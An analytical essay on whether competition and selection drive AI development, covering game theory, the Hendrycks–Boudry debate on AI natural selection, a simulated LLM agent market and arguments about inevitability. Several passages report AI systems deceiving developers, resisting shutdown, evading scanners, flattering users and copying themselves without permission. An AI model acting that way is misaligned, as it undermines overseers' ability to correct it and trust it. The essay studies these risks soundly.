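A simple game shows how people's choices can lead to a result none of them wants. Two firms make electric scooters. Each can go slow and test a new model for a year, or go fast and sell it at once. If both go slow, each makes £3 million. If only one goes fast, it wins most of the customers and makes £4 million, while the other makes £1 million. If both go fast, neither gains customers and both have to pay for faulty scooters, so each makes £2 million.

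| What the rival does | Profit from going slow (£m) | Profit from going fast (£m) | Profit from going fast with a penalty of 1.5 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slow | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Goes fast | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, a firm makes £1 million more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and make £2 million each, though each would have made £3 million if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result is an equilibrium because neither firm can do better by changing its own policy alone. *Architectural innovation* (2012) similarly describes the Internet's architecture as the equilibrium of its users' separate choices, since no central authority tells them which technologies to adopt.

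If a regulator fines every firm that goes fast £1.5 million, going slow becomes better in both rows. Any fine above £1 million would work if the regulator enforces it. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the expected fine is only £0.75 million, so going fast is more profitable again. And if the regulator can fine only one of the firms, that firm will go slow and make £1 million while its rival makes £4 million. Managers may therefore sincerely want a rule that binds every firm but oppose one that binds only their own.

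The firms might also both go slow without a regulator. Suppose they release new models every year, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the rivalry ends, so they can expect about five rounds. Each firm goes slow until the other goes fast, then goes fast for good. A firm that keeps to this arrangement can expect to make £15 million. One that breaks it at the start can expect £4 million in the first round and £2 million in each of the other four, or £12 million in all. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other tested its scooters.

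This result depends on the payoffs. If going fast against a slow rival brought in only £2.8 million, a firm would want to go slow whenever it expected its rival to do the same. The two firms would need some assurance about each other's plans, perhaps from a visit to the test track, but a fine would be unnecessary. Anyone who says that competition leaves firms no choice therefore has to show that the payoffs are like those in the table.

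### Two thousand firms that never change

An industry can also come to consist mostly of fast firms without any firm thinking about its rivals. Imagine 1,000 scooter makers that always go fast and 1,000 that always go slow. Each year 10 per cent of the fast ones and 20 per cent of the slow ones fail, and no new firms start. After ten years about 349 fast firms and 107 slow ones are left, so 76 per cent of the survivors are fast. As in Alchian's theory, the share of fast firms can rise without any firm changing course.

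This example also shows how the same history can look open when we study one firm and determined when we study them all. A fast firm has only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so most fast firms fail too. A historian who studied one that failed might find that it closed because of a fire or a quarrel between partners, and could rightly say that it might have survived. Someone who knew only the two failure rates could still predict the final share of fast firms quite accurately.

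That prediction depends on there being many firms. If there were only two fast firms and two slow ones, and they failed independently, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that only slow firms were left after ten years, and a 34 per cent chance that none were left. Most periods have had only a handful of great powers, so even if selection acts on them, we can predict the results much less confidently than we can for thousands of shops.

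### When going fast stops paying

The two scooter makers in the first example go fast because each acts on what it expects the other to do (anticipation). In the second example, the cause is elimination. Firms may also go fast because of lock-in, when past choices make it too expensive to switch even after the reason for those choices has gone. Dafoe's example is the American city. Once people have spread a city out for cars, it is hard to give it a dense, walkable centre.

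Suppose our scooter makers sold their test tracks when they began to go fast. Customers now care more about safety, and going slow would bring in an extra £1 million a year, but a new track costs £20 million. A firm that plans ten years ahead won't buy one, though it would have kept the old one. Dafoe thinks people claim lock-in too often, because the alternative was usually worse to begin with. To show that petrol cars locked out electric ones in the 1920s, for example, we would need evidence that electric cars could have competed if people had invested in them sooner.

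We can distinguish these causes by what firms do after going fast loses its advantage, but not by counting the fast firms. If the cause was anticipation, managers who notice the change will go slow with their next model. If it was elimination, the old firms won't respond. If fast and slow firms fail at the same rate from the tenth year on, about 76 per cent of the survivors will still be fast until new firms start. If it was lock-in, managers will want to switch but will wait until somebody helps to pay for the track.

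The remedies differ too. An agreement with a reliable fine could solve the problem when firms go fast only because they fear their rivals. It would do little about firms that go fast out of habit, unless the fine drove enough of them out of business. A grant for test tracks would help with lock-in, but it would be wasted on firms that still had their tracks and went fast only out of fear.

In military history, most of the effect of competition probably comes from people anticipating war. Wars are rare when seen up close, as Dafoe says, and much of the pressure works through people who have come to assume the threat is there. He admits that this creates a methodological problem, because one could equally say that an ideology of military greatness drives these people.

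Fear can also be mistaken. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few, but the United States still built about a thousand. Americans' beliefs about the number of Soviet missiles, rather than the actual number, can explain why they had been so alarmed.

### Control by one and control by several

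Neither scooter maker can make both go slow. If only one switches, it loses money while the other sells more. Each firm therefore lacks unilateral control, the power of one actor to change an outcome alone. But the two could both go slow if they agreed to, so they may have joint control, the power of several actors to change an outcome by acting together. An outcome can therefore be beyond each firm's control without being beyond their joint control.

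People often treat the first claim as if it were the second. When an AI company says that a rival would carry on if it stopped, for instance, its claim is about unilateral control. Dafoe keeps the two claims separate. He told 80,000 Hours that if countries could coordinate globally, people could limit their use of AI to what was safe. His theory therefore allows that people can change the result if enough of them act together.

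Competitors can have joint control over an outcome in principle but little in practice. Two managers can meet over lunch, but two thousand would need a way to check one another's tests, someone to collect fines, and a way to deal with newcomers who never signed the agreement. Without these, it is possible that they will all stop, but as unlikely as every driver in London staying at home on Monday.

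Someone outside the competition may also be able to change an outcome that no competitor could change alone. If a single company made the batteries for every scooter, it could refuse to supply them for untested models.

A firm's lack of control over the industry also doesn't excuse everything it does. A firm that goes slow against a fast rival still makes £1 million. Its managers may reasonably decide that earning £1 million less is too great a loss, but they can't truthfully say that they had no choice. They would have a better excuse if going slow meant certain bankruptcy.

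### Ten thousand years of weapons

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) tested several theories about military technology against almost 10,000 years of history before the Industrial Revolution. They recorded which societies occupied 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres square, at the turn of each century. This gave them 373 societies, from independent villages to empires. They scored each society on which of 46 military technologies it used, including metals, projectiles, armour, transport animals and fortifications. They then looked for conditions that predicted an area's score a century later.

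The best predictor of an area's score was its score a century earlier. After that came the spread of iron and cavalry, the size of the world's population, a language related to those of well-armed societies, and closeness to the Silk Routes, which linked the two ends of Eurasia. Farm yields improved the predictions slightly, but that result didn't hold up in every check. The full model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in scores, in large part because armies usually resemble those of a century earlier. A version without the earlier scores, and without the links between related or neighbouring areas, still accounted for 72 per cent.

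Larger and more sophisticated societies had better weapons on average. More surprisingly, neither a society's size nor the sophistication of its government, infrastructure, money and information systems had a consistent positive effect on its later weapons once the model included the other predictors. Being near well-armed areas also had no detectable effect in itself. Arabia, for example, adopted much of the Eurasian military package around the year 300, when its societies were still fairly small but its trade with the Persian and Roman worlds was growing.

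These findings support Dafoe's view that a society's technology depends heavily on its surroundings. They are weaker evidence for competition, which Turchin and colleagues did not measure directly. Traders on the Silk Routes spread ideas as well as news of threats. World population might matter simply because more people means more inventors, as the economist Michael Kremer and others proposed. Their theory takes this form:

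dT/dt = kNT

Here T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which technology grows, which doubles when the population doubles. Nothing in the equation represents rivalry. World population also rose over most of the period, so other things that rose steadily might have predicted the scores about as well. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors may only correlate with the true causes.

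Iron and cavalry give the strongest hint of competition. Mounted archers from the steppe threatened the farming societies to their south, which adopted cavalry and improved their armour, crossbows and walls. But the study gives an area the same score whether its people learned to fight on horseback or new rulers arrived on horseback, so it can't show whether societies changed in anticipation of attack or were eliminated by those that already had cavalry. A historian could look for societies that knew about cavalry but lived behind mountains or sea that riders couldn't cross. If they adopted it as quickly as exposed societies did, learning or prestige would explain its spread better than fear.

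Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested the role of competition more directly. Over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and the changes in concentration came before the changes in adoption. Governments' policies to promote technology were also related to worries about rising competition, which suggests that leaders were anticipating threats. The effect of competition is hard to isolate, though, because the world has only one distribution of power at a time. That distribution has shifted greatly only a few times in two centuries, often around major wars, when much else changed too.

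Competition also doesn't always lead to the same kind of society, so we can't predict what a state will look like just from knowing that it has enemies. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger but looser empires in low-density systems, and larger but more centralised states in high-density ones. It also casts doubt on the familiar idea that foreign rivals make rulers extract more resources, because competition at home already gives rulers a reason to take as much as they can.

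### Who made the rules?

Constructivists can accept the arithmetic about scooters and still object that people made the rules firms compete under, such as laws about patents, debts and injuries. Suppose that courts start to make firms pay for accidents caused by untested scooters, and the failure rates swap, so that 20 per cent of the fast firms and 10 per cent of the slow ones fail each year. After ten years, only about 24 per cent of the survivors are fast. The firms compete as hard as before but the result is the opposite, so blaming unsafe scooters on competition alone leaves out the role of the courts.

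Dafoe could reply that governments compete too, so a country with strict courts may lose its scooter industry to one with lenient courts. That will sometimes happen, but if the strict country applies the same law to imported scooters, foreign firms gain no advantage there by going fast, and only its exporters are at risk. There is no government over governments, although they have sometimes bound themselves, as they did when they agreed to limit CFCs. The objection is therefore strongest where rule-makers can change the rules without losing much to outsiders.

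The two sides also disagree about the effects of telling people that a technology is coming whatever they do. Like Nye, constructivists fear that this discourages people from trying to change the technology. Dotson (2015) studied how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. Dafoe worries more about people who waste their efforts because they don't foresee what will work against them.

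The scooter game suggests that either worry can be justified. With the original payoffs, telling managers that their rivals might go slow won't change their choice, because going fast pays more whatever the rivals do. But if going fast against a slow rival brings in only £2.8 million, two managers who trust each other will both go slow. If they read an article claiming that nobody can stop the race and believe it, both will go fast, and the article will have helped cause the race it described.

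## Are AI systems evolving by natural selection?

The two scooter makers rushed because each feared the other, which didn't require the scooters to evolve. AI companies may rush for similar reasons. Some writers go further and claim that natural selection acts on AI systems themselves. If so, the most common systems may end up with traits that no company wanted. That depends largely on who or what decides which systems get copied.

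### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble older ones, even when a developer trains them from scratch, because developers reuse code, data and designs. And some systems spread further than others because people buy, copy or imitate the ones that work well or cost less.

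This is fairly easy to accept, although Hendrycks requires only resemblance, not copying or definite parents. In one of his examples, Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its next browser, Edge, on the technology that underlies Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread because people at a rival company picked it.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Much of his evidence comes from wild animals, such as lions that kill cubs fathered by other males and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. He expects an AI system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because the first has more options. He also expects systems that are harder to switch off to last longer.

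A system can be selfish in this sense without having any motives, because its behaviour only has to help its own information spread, often at the expense of others. Hendrycks says that a system that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard the power loom was selfish too, so someone could agree that AI will be selfish and expect nothing worse than what looms did to weavers. To reach his more alarming conclusion, that AI systems will lie and resist being switched off, Hendrycks has to show that these traits help a system spread, which doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone.

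Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition. He thinks companies under pressure will adopt the most effective systems and overlook how those systems get their results. He says the strength of the effect depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their makers compete, so even on his account, meeting the conditions for natural selection isn't enough to establish his conclusion.

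### What breeders select for

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He includes breeding by people when he argues that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but means only blind selection, in which nobody sets the criteria, when he argues that selection produces selfishness. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as lions do, but people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

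For Boudry and Friederich, the important question is who controls reproduction. GPT-4's developers decided what to build next and what to release. GPT-4 did not bring about its successor by competing in the wild and copying itself. The process was therefore breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control the copying.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so there is little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection. He may be right that companies have little freedom, but what keeps a company competitive depends on the rules it works under, as it did for the scooter makers. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Boudry and Friederich mention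 Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. The legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

Selection by breeders can still produce dangerous things. An army could breed AI systems for deadliness, as some people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders also get traits they never chose. Boudry and Friederich note that potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous varieties because a dormant gene became active again.

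### A market with twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen with AI. In the simulation, 20 AI agents answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable agents.

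In one version of the market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer and had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The first agents were right only 37 per cent of the time and lost about 215 units a round on average. In another version, instead of fines, agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They broke even at 100 tokens a round, but the first agents used about 309. A third version had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

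| Rule | Right answers, first round | Right answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed when tokens cost money, although no agent gained anything by being wrong. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, but that uses tokens, so the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents didn't know the payment rule and had no memory, so none of them could have planned this.

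With random replacement, accuracy rose to 67 per cent even without selection. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or rewording may tend to make prompts more elaborate. Part of the rise from 37 to 94 per cent with selection may also have come from alteration during copying, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute only the difference between 94 and 67 per cent to selection. In the market with fines, they don't attribute the extra tokens to selection, because the difference from random replacement was too small.

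The researchers set the payments and did the copying, so this was breeder selection. They could have prevented the collapse by fining wrong answers, as they did in the other market. But a company that pays for AI by the token and rarely checks the answers could breed careless systems without meaning to. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use were linked, so their result doesn't show how often this happens.

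### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control of it. They warn that current research is pushing AI toward the ecosystem scenario.

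Ecosystem selection already happens inside closed computer systems. In one called Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them. Over many generations, parasites that exploit the other programs appear, followed by parasites of those parasites.

Müller and his co-authors think that some current methods for developing AI are edging closer to natural selection. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce new versions of themselves. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he condensed into a commentary for *PNAS* in July 2026. He argues that an agent's success depends largely on how well it does on bug-fixing and coding tests that people chose. He seems right about this case, since the agents supply much of the variation but can't set the criteria for success.

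### Many hands on the same models

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think that the comparison with domestic animals is too comforting, because the spread of open models looks to them more like ecology than farming. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then copy and change the models, and users, hobbyists and rivals all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was when thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops through separate and often unthinking choices. He adds that breeders who want different things are less likely to make all AI systems alike, for example all selfish.

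For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. A developer who trains an existing model further, or fine-tunes it, can add a tag that names the parent. The researchers used these tags to build family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. The original model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised, meaning their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have children of their own.

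Laufer and colleagues measured how closely models resemble each other by comparing developers' descriptions of them, including the licence, languages and task. They treat these descriptions as the models' DNA. This overstates the similarity to DNA, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, and two models with identical descriptions can behave quite differently.

Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs of models. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than either was like the parent, which random changes wouldn't produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and 10 of them change at random in each child. Each child differs from the parent in 10 traits and from its sibling in nearly 20. If the same 10 changes occur in both children, they still differ from the parent in 10 traits but are identical to each other.

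Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The child's licence differed from the parent's in about 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, and 84 per cent of these changes followed a single order, broadly from commercial and restrictive licences to looser ones. Some of the new licences may break the parent's terms. The stated task changed in 23 per cent of cases. Derived models listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and for roughly 30 per cent of them it was labelled as automatically generated.

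These findings are good evidence of directed variation, but not of selection. In the Price equation, a difference between a parent and its child belongs to the term for changes during copying. Documentation could get shorter across the site even if every model had the same number of children. To find selection, a researcher would need to check whether models with loose licences have more children than otherwise similar models with strict ones. She would also need to check whether the licence was the reason, perhaps by looking at models whose makers changed only the licence.

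Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that market demand and developers' habits drive the trends. Some of the resemblance may arise simply because many developers fine-tune models with the same software, which also generates their documentation.

The study supports Boudry's view that people are directing the changes. It gives less support to his idea that many breeders will pull in different directions, because many separate developers changed licences and languages in the same direction. If most of them also preferred models that refuse fewer requests, refusals could become rarer across the site without anyone planning it.

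Most of these lineages are also short. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 7 per cent of model downloads from Hugging Face are of models at least two rounds of derivation from the original. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to appear, unless someone programmed it directly. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps with many passing in a few minutes. The small number of generations so far is therefore reassuring about existing models, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

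### Breeding for ability

People have bred cattle for milk and dogs for their coats, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that people breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other animals. Boudry answers that people have made chess programs stronger for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before.

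The chess programs show that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish for power. But they can only choose moves, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to supervise an able system. An agent that writes software or spends money can do damage by mistake, and its owner may find its work harder to check as that work gets more advanced.

Breeders can hold back a particular ability, even one that some customers would have wanted. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model then does somewhat worse on a hacking test. Removing the material is directed variation, and releasing the resulting model is breeder selection against hacking ability. The new model might still hack better than the company's previous one, because it may be better at programming in general, which probably helps with hacking.

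The company's choice might not last if it also published the model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power could then train the model on the kind of material the company had left out. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that selection acts at several stages, so later users can bring back traits that a model's makers had removed. Boudry accepts this and says the blame lies with such users, whom he calls breeders with bad intentions, rather than with blind evolution. That description is fair, but the company would still have no way of recalling the copies.

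In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. If its developers test it on 10,000 tasks, they have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If users then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

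Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have nearly always worked this way, since they chose dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This shows that selection isn't blind just because the breeder doesn't understand what goes on inside the animal. But this doesn't make rare failures less likely. A misjudged puppy puts a few people at risk, while a company may run the same misjudged model for millions of customers.

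### Selecting for evasion

Another objection is that any incomplete attempt to get rid of evolving AI systems favours those that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Imagine 1,000 programs that copy themselves across the internet, ten of which have a quirk that helps hide them from a scanner. Each month the scanner removes 90 per cent of the ordinary programs and 10 per cent of the hidden ones, and the survivors copy themselves until there are 1,000 again. Even if no program knows that the scanner exists, the share of hidden programs rises from 1 per cent to 8 per cent after one month, 45 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three.

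Boudry agrees with this reasoning and thinks that such programs would be very hard to stamp out. He also thinks some AI systems are bound to start reproducing in the wild eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a real catastrophe. To keep AI systems from reproducing in the wild, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose strict controls on replication, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

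A weaker version of the problem can occur under breeder selection. If developers discard models that fail a safety test and build new ones from the rest, they will remove the faults the test detects and leave the others. An undetected fault will then spread if it also helps models score well on something else.

Hendrycks worries about a more sophisticated possibility, that an AI system will understand what its developers are selecting for and behave well only to be selected. Boudry and Friederich find this circular as an account of how AI becomes selfish, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. That is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness through deception, but it doesn't apply to faults that escape selection without any aim behind them. Boudry also argues that deception makes an AI system less fit, since companies retrain their models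 when they find it, but this can be true only of the deception they find.

### Poodles that manipulate people

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet to contain more sugar. Boudry thinks this way of talking no longer explains anything. We could say that a poodle's genes manipulate people into breeding poodles by making the dogs fluffy, but we learn nothing from this if we already know that people like fluffy dogs. If buyers came to want smooth coats, breeders would soon supply them, regardless of what was good for the fluffiness genes. By contrast, no breeder chose the fruit fly's sperm-killing X chromosome, and we can find the explanation for it by asking what benefits the chromosome.

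Boudry also applies this to harmful products. Tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit, so there is no need to call the cigarettes selfish. Profit also explains why an AI companion keeps people talking late into the night, if its maker earns more when they do.

The wrong answers in the simulated market are harder to attribute to anyone's wishes. The payment rule, together with the link between working and accuracy, explains the result and shows how to change it. Pilgrim and colleagues write that the answers resemble the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, but calling the agents selfish adds nothing to this explanation.

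In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes the stronger claim that a language model in use has no interests at all. A moth whose wings deceive birds is more likely to leave offspring, so its genes benefit from the deception. He argues that nothing similar depends on whether a language model deceives anyone. This is true of some models but may be false of others, depending on what developers do with the results. If a company trains its next model to imitate the conversations that users rated most highly, and users rate flattery highly, the present model's flattery will make the next one more flattering. The present model still wouldn't want anything, but its success in pleasing people would affect its successor.

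### What would show ecosystem selection

To show that AI systems are evolving without breeders, researchers would need evidence that the systems copy themselves without human approval, that the copies inherit differences, and that some variants spread because of those differences. Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without permission, which is evidence of the first condition but not of the other two. If a program makes only identical copies of itself, selection has no differences to act on.

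Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check five properties of a system:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether anything, such as rewriting or further training, produces new variants
- whether rewards, market performance or the need to evade removal favour some variants over others
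- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources

They would also make the developers of high-impact agents keep records of which version came from which. These records would be better evidence than Hugging Face tags, because they would cover the prompts, memories and tools that make agents behave differently. The records still wouldn't prove that a variant spread because of how it differed. To test that, researchers could start equal numbers of two variants on similar machines and count the copies after a month, or compare the spread with what random copying would produce, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

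Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose a company's main agent creates helper agents every day and bases each new batch on the helpers that finished their work fastest. A manager has to approve every batch, but she no longer reads the list. Officially, she is still the breeder. The company could test whether she really is by telling her to select for careful work instead of speed. If the next few batches are slower and make fewer mistakes, people still control the selection. If the helpers keep getting faster because the fast ones have already copied themselves before she approves the batch, people no longer control it.

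## Is AI development driven by forces beyond any actor's control?

The manager who approves batches of AI helpers without reading the list could start reading it again, but some well-known statements about AI describe a loss of control that would be harder to reverse. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "forces too powerful to stop", and the founders of the start-up Mechanize have compared humanity to a stream running into a valley. Such statements may mean that no single company can change the course of AI, or that even everyone acting together couldn't. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

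### Amodei's bus and his trap

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called the progress of AI "inexorable" but wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He said people could still change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and how AI reaches society.

He didn't list the forces there, but he identified one later in the essay. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected geopolitical incentives to make any slowdown essentially impossible. If the United States had a lead of one or two years, it could use part of that lead to learn how AI models work inside before building the most powerful ones. So he thought that even during competition, the pace depended on the size of the lead, which governments could increase by keeping advanced chips from China. His argument is about what governments do while they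 compete, so it gives no reason to think they couldn't agree to slow AI down.

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he went further and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He described several obstacles, which constrain different people and have different remedies.

| Amodei's reason | Whose control it limits | What could weaken it |
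|---|---|---|
| The recipe for powerful AI is simple | Anyone who hopes to keep it secret | Control of the chips that the recipe requires |
| Other companies would build it nearly as fast | A single company | A law that binds all of them |
| Authoritarian countries would keep going | Companies and governments in democracies | Chip controls, or an agreement that each side can check |
| AI could earn trillions of dollars a year | Legislators who want to restrain it | Public pressure, or liability that makes careless AI less profitable |

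Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) singled out the point about money as Amodei's bleakest. He called it a trap, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that people will find it very difficult to restrain. But "very difficult" is a weaker claim than "untenable", and Amodei's essay also proposes a way to slow the pace slightly. Democracies would deny chips to authoritarian states and use the time they gained to build AI more carefully. That plan can work only because the method for building AI, though simple, is useless without chips.

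Amodei also wrote that AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or perhaps from when they learned to control fire. Even if he is right, AI's inevitability does not determine how quickly it develops. The claim would have been just as true in 1950, and it is compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2027 or in 2227.

### Mechanize's stream

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny much more directly that people have joint control over technological development. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now", and that barriers will only delay this. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, and they conclude that its only real choice is whether to speed up that automation or wait for others to do it.

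They say the stream follows physical constraints and economic incentives. Part of their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same device independently. This is better evidence that a device was coming than of when it would come or what form it would take. As an example from AI, they infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

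Two years is a short wait, but we can't infer from it how long the wait would have been without OpenAI. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago lists decisions that he thinks brought modern AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have made more money by keeping it secret. Wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there didn't expect it to succeed. Decades may be an overestimate, since other researchers might have taken the same steps a few years later. To find out, a historian would have to examine how close rivals were to taking each step.

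Barnett and colleagues also list restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, but Protestants printed their books anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but encryption software spread over the internet. In each case, some governments tried to hold back a technology that people elsewhere were free to use, so the failures are good evidence against unilateral control but little evidence about what governments could do together.

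Barnett and colleagues see the true test as a technology that nothing else can replace, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries have built despite efforts to stop them. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could make them, and South Africa dismantled its own. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Governments have greatly limited who has the bomb and how many there are, even though they haven't got rid of it. If they did the same with the most powerful AI, the future would be very different from one without limits.

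Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence against their view. They end up claiming only that people can't forgo technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that nothing could refute this claim, because whenever people abandon a technology, a defender can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. The objection is fair unless Barnett and colleagues judge the advantage before they know the outcome. They have done this for AI by predicting that systems that replace workers entirely will beat those that assist them.

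They defend that prediction with the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to run it, whereas a company could make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. This is a real advantage, but its size depends partly on how much the law makes the company pay when a robot injures someone, and on how governments tax robots and wages.

Physics shapes only part of the valley, and people can change the part they made. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments and investors paid for long before it could compete with coal and oil on price. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power was easy to restrict because there were other sources of energy. The history of renewables suggests that people can sometimes create a good alternative where there wasn't one.

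Even a delay may matter more than the image of a stream suggests. *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post by keller, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but points out that some water is still in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The route matters too. Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever anyone did, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. A prediction only that British rule would end would have been right about all three countries but would have left out what mattered most to the people who lived there.

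### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system plotting against them, and without technology wanting anything. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Shops supply what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

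If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, each firm has a reason to use it, and firms that refuse may go out of business. Workers then earn less and have less influence as customers. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by half of all workers would stop 40 per cent of its revenue. If wages later provide only 10 per cent, the same strike would stop 5 per cent. The government could then ignore the strikers with little loss of revenue, even if no minister wished them harm.

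Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order, so a government that replaced them with machines would lose another reason to be careful about how it treats people. Some remedies for one problem would make another worse. If the state gave money to everyone who had lost a job, people could keep buying things, but they would become dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

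The forces in this account are ordinary incentives, competition and the links between institutions. The evidence is mostly historical comparisons and reasoning about what firms and governments would do. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to check whether gradual disempowerment is happening, such as measuring AI's share of GDP or counting how many major company decisions AI systems make. Their argument doesn't show that nobody can slow AI down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. If governments slowed that progress, the rest of the argument would apply later or more weakly.

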